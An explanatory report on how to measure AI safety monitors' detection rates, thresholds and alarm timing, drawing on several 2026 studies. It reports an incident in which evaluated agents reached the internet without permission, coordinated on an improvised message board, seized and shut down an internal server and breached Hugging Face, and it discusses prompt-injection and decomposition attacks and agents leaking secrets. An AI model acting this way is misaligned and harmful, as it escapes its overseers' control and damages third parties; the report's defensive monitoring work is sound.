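The judge was therefore much better at recognising a loop than at locating its start. On Apertus, it misplaced 13 of the 139 onsets by at least 256 tokens, placing ten of them between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late.

Labeling the onset too late adds the length of the delay to every alarm's lead time. If a loop begins at token 1,000 but the judge puts the onset at token 1,500, an alarm at token 1,300 is counted as 200 tokens early when it was actually 300 tokens late. When De Negri and colleagues replaced the judge's labels with the reviewers', the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that monitors flagged fell by up to 5 percentage points on Apertus, and by up to 12 points on prompts from unfamiliar sources. On the other two models, it changed by about one point at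 most.

The definition of the onset changes the measured lead time, just as an error in locating it would. De Negri and colleagues place the onset at the first token of the first loop, before a reader could know that the text will repeat. If they had chosen the first repetition instead, every lead time would have been one loop longer.

The reviewers' figures are also limited, because only one person read each response, and that person could see the judge's verdict, onset and explanation, which may have encouraged agreement. The judge's task was also easy, since nearly all the responses it evaluated were loops.

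When dangerous runs are rare, even a small error rate can make most of the "dangerous" labels wrong. Suppose a judge reads the million runs from the first section, recognises all 100 dangerous ones and mislabels 1% of the safe ones. It would label 10,099 runs as dangerous, of which 9,999 are safe. A detection rate measured on those labels would mainly show how often the monitor flags safe runs that the judge mislabelled.

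### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a monitor catches all 20 cases in a test. A monitor with true detection rate *d* does this with probability *d*^20, which is 5% when *d* is about 86%. A lower rate would make a perfect score less than 5% likely, so 86% is the 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate. With *n* cases and no misses, the bound is 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Cases, all caught | 95% lower bound |
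|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

This bound puts the whole 5% error probability at the low end because it is meant only to show how bad the monitor could be. The two-sided interval used earlier would give a lower limit of 83% for 20 out of 20.

To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 95% of dangerous cases, a team needs it to catch 59 out of 59. A monitor with a true detection rate of 99% would do that only 55% of the time, so it is wiser to plan a larger test that allows for misses. The team can allow one miss in 93 cases, or two in 124.

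A near-perfect score is easy to raise when it is unclear which test cases are dangerous. If a monitor catches 58 of 59 dangerous cases, the lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 92%. Its developer can often argue that the missed case was only role-play, and dropping that case raises the bound to 95%. Testers should decide which cases count as dangerous before they run the monitor.

The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. If the 59 cases are staged, the result is little evidence of how well the monitor detects other kinds of misconduct. Finding 59 natural cases at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 590,000 runs, and someone would have to identify the dangerous ones without relying on the monitor.

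### Misses among runs that nobody reviews

Staff usually review only the runs that raised an alarm. In the million-run example, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 dangerous runs. Staff who check all 10,089 alarms will find those 90 but never see the other ten. Every dangerous run they know about raised an alarm, so the detection rate in their records is 100%. It would still be 100% if the monitor had flagged only five of the dangerous runs. This is called *verification bias*, where the detector's decisions determine which cases staff check.

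In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a program to put likely false alarms at the front of the review queue. In their tests of agent monitors, 39% to 58% of alarms were on safe runs. The program learns partly from runs already known to be safe, but the monitor passed those runs and flagged the false alarms, so without a correction the program could simply learn to copy the monitor's decisions. Their method tries to correct for this and may save reviewers a lot of time. It can't reveal dangerous runs that the monitor missed, because every run in the queue raised an alarm.

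To find misses, somebody has to review runs that raised no alarm. Suppose the team reviews 3,000 of the 989,911 unflagged runs, picked at random, and finds nothing dangerous. By the same reasoning as before, up to about 0.1% of the unflagged runs, or about 990, could still be dangerous. The detection rate could then be as low as 90 out of 1,080, or 8%.

If a good monitor had missed ten dangerous runs, a sample of this size from the unflagged runs would contain none of them 97% of the time. But if a monitor had missed 300 dangerous runs, and so caught only 23%, the sample would still be clean 40% of the time. To show that the monitor caught at least half of the dangerous runs, the team would need to review about 32,000 unflagged runs and find no dangerous ones.

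### Choosing which unflagged runs to review

Reviewers can find misses faster by checking runs where misses are likely, such as those that scored just below the threshold or those by agents with access to passwords. This *targeted sampling* can prove that the monitor misses some dangerous runs and show what they look like. It does not give a detection rate by itself, because the reviewed runs are not typical.

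*Weighted sampling* corrects this by giving every run a known chance of review and weighting each dangerous run found by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the team reviews 2,000 of the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged runs, or one in five, and 1,000 of the remaining 979,911. It finds two dangerous runs in the suspicious group and none in the rest. Each of the two counts as five, so the team estimates that the detector missed ten dangerous runs and caught 90% of them overall.

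That estimate depends heavily on the remaining runs being almost all safe. After only 1,000 clean reviews, as many as 2,900 of those runs could be dangerous and the detection rate could be 3%, which is worse than the 8% from the same number of purely random reviews. A single dangerous run among the 1,000 reviewed would have counted as 980 misses. If reviewers use the monitor's own score to pick out suspicious runs, a well-hidden attack will be in the large group from which few runs are reviewed. Both kinds of sampling also depend on reviewers recognising a dangerous run when they see one.

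A second monitor can also be used to estimate the first monitor's detection rate. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 dangerous runs among those the second monitor flags, and the first monitor had flagged 54 of them. If the two monitors' misses are unrelated, the first monitor's detection rate is about 90%. Monitors that look for the same signs tend to miss the same runs, which makes this estimate too high. The second monitor should therefore work as differently as possible from the first, perhaps by reading an agent's actions if the first reads its reasoning.

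None of these methods covers runs that the monitor never read. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous runs it reads, but reads only 80% of the traffic, catches 72% of all dangerous runs if they are equally common in the unread traffic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators check what share of a company's agent traffic its monitors cover. They could also sample the flagged runs, because later filters sometimes discard them before anyone reviews them.

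### Replaying a monitor on a known incident

Incomplete monitoring was part of the problem in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it was already monitoring agents' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes other warnings the company had.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
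|---|---|---|
| Late May | a team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | a security tool reported systematic probing of the research network | responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't required |
| July 5 | an alert followed the failure of an internal software server | responders found that agents had taken control of the server and shut it down; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
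| July 19 | a security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them to the breach the next day |

The last alert came six days after the breach ended. OpenAI says its current monitoring system "would have caught" the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

A replay like this is worth doing. If the monitor had raised no alarm on the recorded runs, OpenAI would have learned of a serious gap. A successful replay shows that the monitor can detect these runs and how early it would have raised an alarm.

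But the replay tests a monitor on an event chosen because people already knew it was dangerous. OpenAI also writes that during its investigation it used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising the types of behaviour in the incident, and the replayed monitor may have included those improvements. Even if it did not, one hit out of one gives a lower bound of only 5% on the detection rate. The many agents involved don't make the sample much larger, because they shared a message board and copied each other's methods.

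"Would have caught" also suggests that an alarm would have changed the outcome. On June 27 a tool did raise an alarm, and people investigated it and found the right evaluation, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes an alarm more likely to stop an attack, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive.

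Outside investigators did not settle the question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. None of the four warnings in the table falls in that period. Redwood Research says on its website that the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and that their task did not include confirming its claims.

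A more informative replay would use a version of the monitor that OpenAI had frozen before anyone studied the incident. It would run that version on all the agent traffic from May to July to show how many other alarms responders would have had to handle on the same days. It would also include other incidents that the monitor's builders had not examined.

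## Setting thresholds and scoring the timing of AI alarms

A frozen monitor also needs a frozen threshold, because a team that adjusts it on the test runs is making a post-hoc choice.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audits monitors that read a language model's activations. Most of the procedure would suit any monitor:

1. Declare what the monitor should predict, at what point in a run it reads its data, and the unit of counting.
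2. Split the data by task into separate parts for training, calibration and testing. All attempts at one task go into the same part.
3. Train the monitor, then set the threshold using only the benign units in the calibration part. Each unit contributes its highest score, since one high score is enough for a false alarm.
4. Freeze the monitor and the threshold.
5. Run the test set once, without replacing runs that fail for technical reasons.
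6. Report the false-alarm rate that the test actually produced, next to the budget.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In one of the audit's data sets, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the published training set, so Gao reports the results for the other 762 separately.

### How many benign cases a threshold needs

Suppose a team sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* benign calibration units. The threshold breaks a false-alarm budget *a* if more than a share *a* of all benign units would score above it. For that to happen, every one of the *m* calibration units must have missed the top share *a* of benign scores, and the chance of this is (1 − *a*)^*m*. To keep that chance at or below an allowed error *d*, the team needs

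*m* ≥ log(*d*) / log(1 − *a*).

| False-alarm budget | Benign units needed, with *d* = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer units, no threshold can be certified. The units must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one unit. The table of perfect test scores also included 59 and 299 because the arithmetic is the same.

A team with only the minimum of 59 benign units will set its threshold higher than necessary and miss dangerous runs that a lower one would catch. A new benign unit has a 1 in 60 chance of scoring above the highest of the 59, so a threshold certified for a 5% false-alarm budget will produce only 1.7% false alarms on average. With 93 units the team can set the threshold at the second-highest score, and with 124 at the third-highest. One of the calibration sets in the audit had 372 units, which allowed a threshold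 at the twelfth-highest score and an expected false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

A strict false-alarm budget requires far more calibration data. In the million-run example, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 1 in 11,000, and certifying a threshold for that rate takes about 33,000 benign runs. If the team samples that many runs from real traffic in which 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, about three will be dangerous, and a good monitor will give those three the highest scores. A threshold set above their scores would miss every similar run. Somebody therefore has to review the highest-scoring calibration runs before the team sets the threshold.

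### An AUROC of 0.92 and no detections

Gao's test with planted instructions uses AgentDojo, an environment that places an attacker's commands in the output of an AI agent's tools. An agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B tried each test case ten times. The monitors read each attempt just after the agent received the planted instruction and predicted whether it would obey.

False alarms and catches are counted per case. A monitor raises a false alarm on a case if it flags at least one safe attempt, and catches a case if it flags at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Of the 82 cases, 75 included a safe attempt and 38 included an unsafe one, so 31 included both.

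| What the monitor reads | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent has seen | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Both of these | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Average of all activations | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

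The monitor in the last row had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, the highest in this test. At its 5% threshold, it caught none of the 38 cases and raised no false alarms, so no score in the test set exceeded the threshold.

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 can miss every dangerous attempt when false alarms are limited to 5%. Suppose 8% of benign attempts score higher than every dangerous attempt, and the other 92% score lower than all of them. A random dangerous attempt then outscores a random benign one 92% of the time, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 5% lies above all the dangerous attempts. This can happen because AUROC counts all benign scores equally, while a strict threshold depends only on the highest few.

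At the 10% budget, the first three monitors caught more than half of the cases, but their false-alarm rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. The calibration set was large enough, with 100 benign cases. The last-token monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest score among these cases, which should produce false alarms on about 5% of similar cases. Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases would be about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. They probably came from different distributions, even though the model, the environment and the type of attack were the same.

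An average over all tasks can also hide a high false-alarm rate on one group of tasks. At the 5% budget, both false alarms from the text monitor came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and under 3% overall.

The results depend heavily on the number of attempts per case. When Gao used only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated the thresholds, the text monitor caught 36% of dangerous cases at the 5% budget, compared with 5% when each case had ten attempts. More attempts mean more chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise. A threshold or detection rate calculated for ten attempts therefore isn't reliable for an agent that tries each task once.

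Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt. It had 38, so Gao labels the test as having insufficient support. Gao was right to follow the rule, but the result is still informative, because a monitor with a true detection rate of 10% would miss all 38 cases only about 2% of the time.

In another test, the monitor had to predict whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task. The monitor's AUROC was 0.87, but the calibration set had only 23 independent benign units. A 10% budget needs 29, and the strictest budget that 23 can support is about 12%. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. A carelessly made table would show this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

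### Two tests in which activations helped

Gao compared monitors that read only text with monitors that also used activations. Activations did improve detection in the audit's other two tests. In one, the monitor had to recognise requests with high stakes for the user. In the other, it had to predict, before the small open model Llama-3.2-3B had written anything, whether the model would refuse a request.

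| Task | Budget | Detection rate, text only | Detection rate, text and activations | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 5% | 38% | 64% | 15 to 43 points |
| High-stakes requests | 10% | 67% | 74% | −2 to 22 points |
| Refusals | 5% | 61% | 72% | 8 to 14 points |
| Refusals | 10% | 74% | 78% | 1 to 7 points |

When Gao removed the requests that also appeared in the training set, the gain on refusals was still about 8 points at the 5% budget. These are real improvements at the low false-alarm rates that users care about, and they are largest at the stricter budget. But the combined monitors' AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 suggest much better performance than users would get, since about a third of high-stakes requests are still missed. Neither monitor reached the 80% detection rate that the audit required at both budgets. The text monitor for high-stakes requests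 used only words, so a stronger text monitor might have reduced the gain.

Choosing a monitor by AUROC can mean choosing the worse one. In an exploratory run on the refusal data, Gao trained a monitor to do well only at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. AUROC and detection at a fixed budget can therefore move in opposite directions. The run is weak evidence for the training method, because the test results were already known and a similar attempt at the 5% budget made detection much worse.

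### Scoring alarms against the onset

A threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate can still produce alarms that come too late. De Negri and colleagues built the PREWARN protocol to measure this. It sets the threshold on validation data at a chosen error rate, runs the monitor on the test data, and compares the time of each alarm with the time of onset.

De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on repetitive loops in three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, on subjects including mathematics, programming and medicine. The researchers kept all ten answers to a prompt in the same split. They used 1,701 prompts for training, 364 for validation and 365 for the main test. The other 1,200 came from two sources that they kept out of training and validation. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses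 raised an alarm. On the main test, the probes had false-alarm rates of 4.5% to 5.6%.

The *early-warning rate* is the share of detected loops in which the first alarm came before the onset. For comparison, De Negri and colleagues calculated the same rate for random alarms with the same false-alarm budget. A random first alarm can fall anywhere in the response, so its early-warning rate depends only on how late the loops begin. These are the results for the basic probes, which read the model's own activations:

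| Model | Loops in the test | AUROC | Early-warning rate | Early-warning rate of random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama | 284 | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before the loop |
| Mistral | 315 | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after the loop began |

The AUROCs are almost identical, but only the Apertus and Llama probes usually gave advance warning. In the 256-token warning window before the loop's onset, the Apertus probe flagged 19% of tokens, compared with 6% of earlier tokens, and the Llama probe flagged 9%, compared with 3%. Both seem to have detected some sign of the coming loop. The Mistral probe flagged 3% of tokens in the window and 5% of earlier ones, so it does not seem to have detected any.

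Early warning also depends on how many false alarms are allowed. When De Negri and colleagues let only 1% of healthy responses raise an alarm, the early-warning rate fell to 43% on Apertus, 18% on Llama and 8% on Mistral, and the median first alarm on all three models came after the loop had begun. The probes therefore warn before most loops on two models at a 5% false-alarm rate, but on none at 1%. At 5%, the Apertus probe flagged about 200 healthy responses in the main test, compared with 116 looping ones, so software that stopped every flagged response would stop more healthy responses than looping ones.

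De Negri and colleagues also trained probes that read a lightly modified copy of the model, which takes extra computation. On Apertus, the best of these flagged 58% of the tokens in the warning window, about three times as many as the basic probe. But it also flagged 40% of the tokens before the window, and its early-warning rate was only slightly higher, at 72%. Reporting only the share of the window flagged would greatly overstate the improvement.

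### Why AUROC misses the timing

To calculate AUROC, De Negri and colleagues gave each response the highest score of any of its tokens. It makes no difference whether that token comes before the loop or 3,000 tokens into it. They demonstrated this by altering the scores of three Apertus probes, with a 1% budget. In one version they kept each response's highest score and erased the others, which left early warnings in at most 2% of detected loops. In another they shuffled the scores within each response, which raised the figure to about 95%. Neither change affected the AUROC. (Shuffling isn't a usable method, since it moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response.)

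AUROC is therefore a poor guide for choosing a probe that should warn early. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 ways of training a probe on Apertus and compared the rankings using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by AUROC on the validation data had a coefficient of only 0.33 with the ranking on the test data by the share of the warning window the probes flagged. Ranking by that share on the validation data instead raised the coefficient to 0.94.

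Random alarms had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 in this study, even though they ignore the text, because looping responses are usually longer than healthy ones. A looping response always runs to the limit of 4,096 tokens, while most healthy responses end much sooner, and a longer response has more chances to receive a high random score. For example, if a healthy response has 500 tokens, the highest of the 4,596 random scores in the two responses is equally likely to fall on any token, so it falls in the looping response with probability 4,096/4,596, or 0.89.

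An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore the wrong baseline for random guessing here, and even 0.90 would not be evidence that a monitor had learned anything about loops. The same problem can occur with AI agents if dangerous runs tend to last longer than safe ones and the evaluator scores each run by its most suspicious step. The evaluator can find the right baseline by giving every step a random score and calculating the AUROC, or remove the problem by comparing runs only up to the same step.

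### Credit for alarms inside an interval

An alarm can also come too early to be useful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a monitor credit only if its first alarm falls inside an interval. The interval begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends with the action that completes the attacker's goal. The paper calls the share of harmful transcripts with such an alarm the *interval credit*.

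In one transcript, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, harvests passwords, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first alarm at message 30 would earn credit. An alarm at message 1 would earn none, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet, and an alarm at message 71 would come after the theft.

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, which a language model wrote from existing test cases. Some contain planted instructions, and others contain *decomposition attacks*, in which the user splits a harmful request into parts that look innocent. Four monitors that ran on the open model Gemma 4 had these results on decomposition attacks, with false alarms on at most 10% of benign transcripts:

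| What the monitor does | AUROC | Detection rate | Interval credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything so far and rates the overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything so far and rates the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts suspicious passages and rates those | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest detection rate has the lowest interval credit. Nearly all of the lost credit is due to alarms raised before the interval, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

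Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold for these results on the same transcripts they used for evaluation, which they say is optimistic. When they set thresholds on separate calibration data, interval credit on decomposition attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A fall of that size would take the best monitor in the table from 50% to about 38%.

Interval credit leaves more room for this kind of tuning than an ordinary detection rate does. Lowering the threshold can only add detections, so the best threshold for the detection rate is the lowest one that the false-alarm budget allows. Interval credit can rise or fall, because a lower threshold catches transcripts that the monitor would have missed but also makes some timely first alarms too early. The best threshold for interval credit balances these two effects, so it depends on the particular transcripts.

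Scores also depend heavily on exactly where the interval starts. When Pramod and colleagues also accepted alarms up to four messages early, the five monitors they examined gained 14 to 27 points of credit. Another language model had placed the start of each interval, and such labels are often slightly wrong.

PREWARN rewards an alarm that comes before the onset, whereas this benchmark gives such an alarm no credit. The difference is reasonable if the user would act differently on the two alarms. Stopping a response shortly before it falls into a loop saves computation and loses little. Stopping an agent before it has done anything harmful may interrupt a legitimate task, and the agent might have refused the harmful part anyway. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that rate the agent's actions still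 flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. The benchmark counts those flags as false alarms, but a company that wanted to find malicious users would count them as hits. An evaluator can serve both uses by reporting early, timely and late alarms separately.

### How much notice other AI monitors give

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, study *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Repeatedly testing the model's answers takes a lot of computation, so every ten training steps their monitor instead measures how far the model's activations have moved along seven directions that represent traits such as honesty and power-seeking. It uses these measurements to estimate the share of misaligned answers and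 raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%.

On 468 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from 36 training runs, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm by the checkpoint where the measured share of misaligned answers crossed 6%. In the other four, it raised the alarm late or not at all.

"At or before" combines advance warnings with detections at the same checkpoint, so the 20 runs can't all be counted as early warnings. Simultaneous alarms are expected because Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate the current share of misaligned answers, and a perfect estimate would cross 6% at the same checkpoint as the share itself. They present the monitor as a lightweight signal for when to run more demanding tests, and it can serve that purpose without advance warning.

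In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) looks at a much shorter timescale. One AI agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, which its operator has told it never to share. Another agent keeps asking for it for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times and then gives in. A probe reads the first agent's activations just before that agent starts each message or tool call.

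On the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe identified the call that leaks the secret with an AUROC of 0.98. Raghav compares each call only with calls from the same scenario and the same round, so a monitor based only on conversation length would score exactly 0.5. At a threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls, the probe caught 82% of the leaking calls. A simple word-count classifier trained on the same calls had an AUROC of 0.96, so most of the probe's performance comes from training on labelled examples and little from reading activations.

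The probe's lead time is only a single call, because it is only modestly accurate at predicting whether the agent will leak the secret in the current round or the next, and weak at predicting whether it will ever leak it. That is enough time for software to hold back the message, but far too little for a person to review the case.

Raghav also set the threshold on easy benign cases, using calls from conversations where nobody asked for the secret. The 5% false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence about calls where the agent is asked and refuses. The rate is per call, and Raghav reports that stopping an agent at any alarm would halt most benign conversations. The probe also flags disclosures that the operator permits, because it responds more to an upcoming disclosure than to a breach of the rule.

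### When a fixed threshold stops working

A certified threshold is valid only for new units from the same source as the calibration units. The most obvious danger after deployment is a change in the traffic. The AgentDojo test produced about twice the budgeted false alarms on new tasks in the same environment. In PREWARN, the threshold was instead stricter than the user had asked for on the two sources that were new to the probes. Fewer than 1% of healthy responses raised an alarm, but warnings came later, and the early-warning rate of the basic probes fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

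Updating the model can change its activations and therefore a probe's scores, even if the traffic stays the same. Nghiem and colleagues say that their monitor may need recalibration after a change in the model's architecture, initial alignment, training method or length of training. When they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the activations had moved almost as far as they ever would by the tenth step, so the size of the movement no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

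A change in how people use the agent can have the same effect. If the operator lets it retry failed tasks or work for longer, each unit contains more chances for a false alarm. Stopping the agent at the first alarm changes the unit too, because the later attempts never happen, and Gao says that this policy needs its own calibration. Attackers may also learn which behaviour raises an alarm and avoid it, which the calibration can't account for because it uses only benign cases.

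Recalibrating after every change is sensible, but each new threshold adds another chance of error. If each threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, and ten are set on independent data, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will exceed it.

A team can notice a change in the false-alarm rate quickly. With 1,000 benign runs a day and a true rate of 5%, it should see about 50 false alarms a day and only rarely fewer than 35 or more than 65. A rise to 19% would be obvious on the first day, and a fall to 1% deserves the same attention. A fall in the detection rate is much harder to notice, because dangerous runs are so rare that missing all of them would hardly change the number of alarms. The team can rerun a fixed set of dangerous test cases after each update to check that the monitor still catches them, but this would not show whether real attacks had changed.

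## Selective reporting, and what a complete report states

A developer who freezes a monitor and its threshold can still make it look better than it is by publishing only some of the results. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of the random detector, each with its own random alarms, and tests them on the same ten breakdowns with the five-day window. On average, a version catches 2.2 breakdowns and the best of the 20 catches about 4.8. The chance that at least one version catches five or more is 63%. If one catches exactly five and the team reports only that version, the hits, the window, the alarm fraction and the p-value of 0.049 are all correct, but readers can't correct the p-value for 20 versions unless the report mentions the other 19.

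### Reporting the best of many runs

Developers of neural networks usually have several versions to choose from, because training starts from random numbers. Repeating it with a different *seed*, the number that sets the random sequence, gives a slightly different model. Lyu calls reporting only the best seed endemic in machine learning, and measures how good this practice can make a detector with no skill look.

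The main test used 250 series of measurements from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with a single anomaly. For every series, Lyu generated 41 sets of scores that ignored where the anomaly was. Ten were pure noise, ten drifted up and down at random, ten had one spike in a random place, ten had regular spikes, and one was constant. Six real detectors scored the same series. Lyu then measured how often the best of *N* random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector, and called a measure gameable if this happened on at least a quarter of the series.

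| Measure | *N* = 1 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1, which rewards alarms for being close to the anomaly in time | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K = 50% | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

None of the measures adopted to replace point adjustment was gameable with one attempt. Affiliation-F1 crossed the 25% line at three attempts, and AUROC and its relatives at 9 to 11. The precision-recall measures stayed low except for one, under which random scores matched the real detectors on 52% of series. Lyu sets that measure aside because the real detectors also scored badly under it on those series.

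AUROC is easy to inflate here because each series has only one short anomaly. A slowly drifting score hardly changes during the anomaly, so its AUROC is roughly the share of the record where the score is lower than it is during the anomaly. If that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best AUROC among ten such scores exceeds 0.9 about 65% of the time.

Precision doesn't rise in the same way. In a typical series the anomaly covers 0.34% of the points, so even if a drifting score puts the whole anomaly in its top tenth, only 3.4% of the points in that tenth are anomalous. The best real detector had a median precision-recall area of 0.51, far higher than such a score can reach. Affiliation-F1 fails because alarms misplaced by four times the anomaly's length still get nearly full marks, so a single random score already gets about 0.68.

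Lyu repeated the test on other benchmarks, and no measure could be gamed with one attempt on any of them. With 41 attempts, even the safer measures could be gamed on NAB, a collection of 52 series. Random scores matched the real detectors on 25% of these series under one precision-recall measure, on 25% to 29% under PA%K, and on 35% under another F1 score. Anomalies make up about 10% of the points in a typical NAB series, which probably helps random scores, though the match rates across benchmarks don't simply follow the share of anomalies. On another benchmark, SMD, the real detectors performed so well that random scores rarely came close under any of the main measures.

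Lyu chose the six real detectors, and stronger ones might change some of the rates. They would hardly change the AUROC and affiliation-F1 results, because the real detectors already scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the series where random scores matched them. Lyu advises authors to report a single run or disclose *N*. A team with ten seeds could also publish the average and range of all ten, which would show how much the result depends on luck.

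Choosing which measure to publish is another kind of selection. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, list nine properties that a good measure should have, such as preferring earlier alarms and fewer false ones. None of the 37 existing measures they examined has all nine, and no two measures ranked a set of 16 invented detectors in the same order. Lyu found that measures agreed more on real detectors, but the ones that replaced point adjustment still disagreed about which detector was best on 84% of the series. An author looking for a measure that ranks their detector first therefore has a good chance of finding one.

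### Studying only the cases where the event happened

Researchers often test a warning sign by collecting known disasters and looking at what came before them. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that this can produce a warning sign where none exists. Ecologists expect a lake or a fish stock near a tipping point to fluctuate more widely (rising variance) and recover more slowly, so that each measurement resembles the last more closely (rising autocorrelation). Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so the population never approached a tipping point.

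In 266 simulations, the population collapsed because of an unlucky run of deaths. Boettiger and Hastings measured whether variance and autocorrelation were rising just before each collapse. Many of the collapsed populations showed a stronger rise than identical populations that survived. To collapse, a population had to move quickly away from its normal size. That movement itself raises both measures, and every record selected because it ended in collapse contains one.

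Boettiger and Hastings argue that these should not count as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse. A collapse was still unlikely when the forecast was made, because a population that has drifted from its normal size usually returns to it. Although the sign is likely to appear before a collapse, a population that shows it is unlikely to collapse. Confusing these two probabilities is the prosecutor's fallacy named in the paper's title.

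A developer of an AI monitor can make the same mistake by studying only known break-ins. Even if the monitor's score rose before eight out of ten of these break-ins, its precision may be very low because break-ins are rare.

Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, so that the researcher also sees the copies that survive. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a more recent review, also prefers evidence from replicate systems and treats such warnings as hypotheses that need further investigation. A fitted model of an approaching tipping point gave no false warnings on the 266 collapses, though Boettiger and Hastings caution that such models aren't immune to the bias.

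### Scoring forecasters only when disaster strikes

The public usually judges forecasts after something terrible has happened. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the lack of a public warning before the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use this case to show that always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy when forecasts are scored only on extreme events.

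They demonstrate it with a simulated quantity that averages 0 and exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time. One forecaster knows everything that anyone could know in advance. Another, the "extremist", has the same knowledge but always adds 2.5 to the forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all occasions | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

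The extremist, who always forecasts too high, comes closer on the highest outcomes because chance usually helped push those outcomes above what anyone could have foreseen. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate, since they face no penalty if the disaster doesn't come and nobody checks the forecast.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. If a monitor gives each of 1,000 runs a 1% chance of being dangerous, about ten of them should turn out to be dangerous. They also recommend scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes but still score every case.

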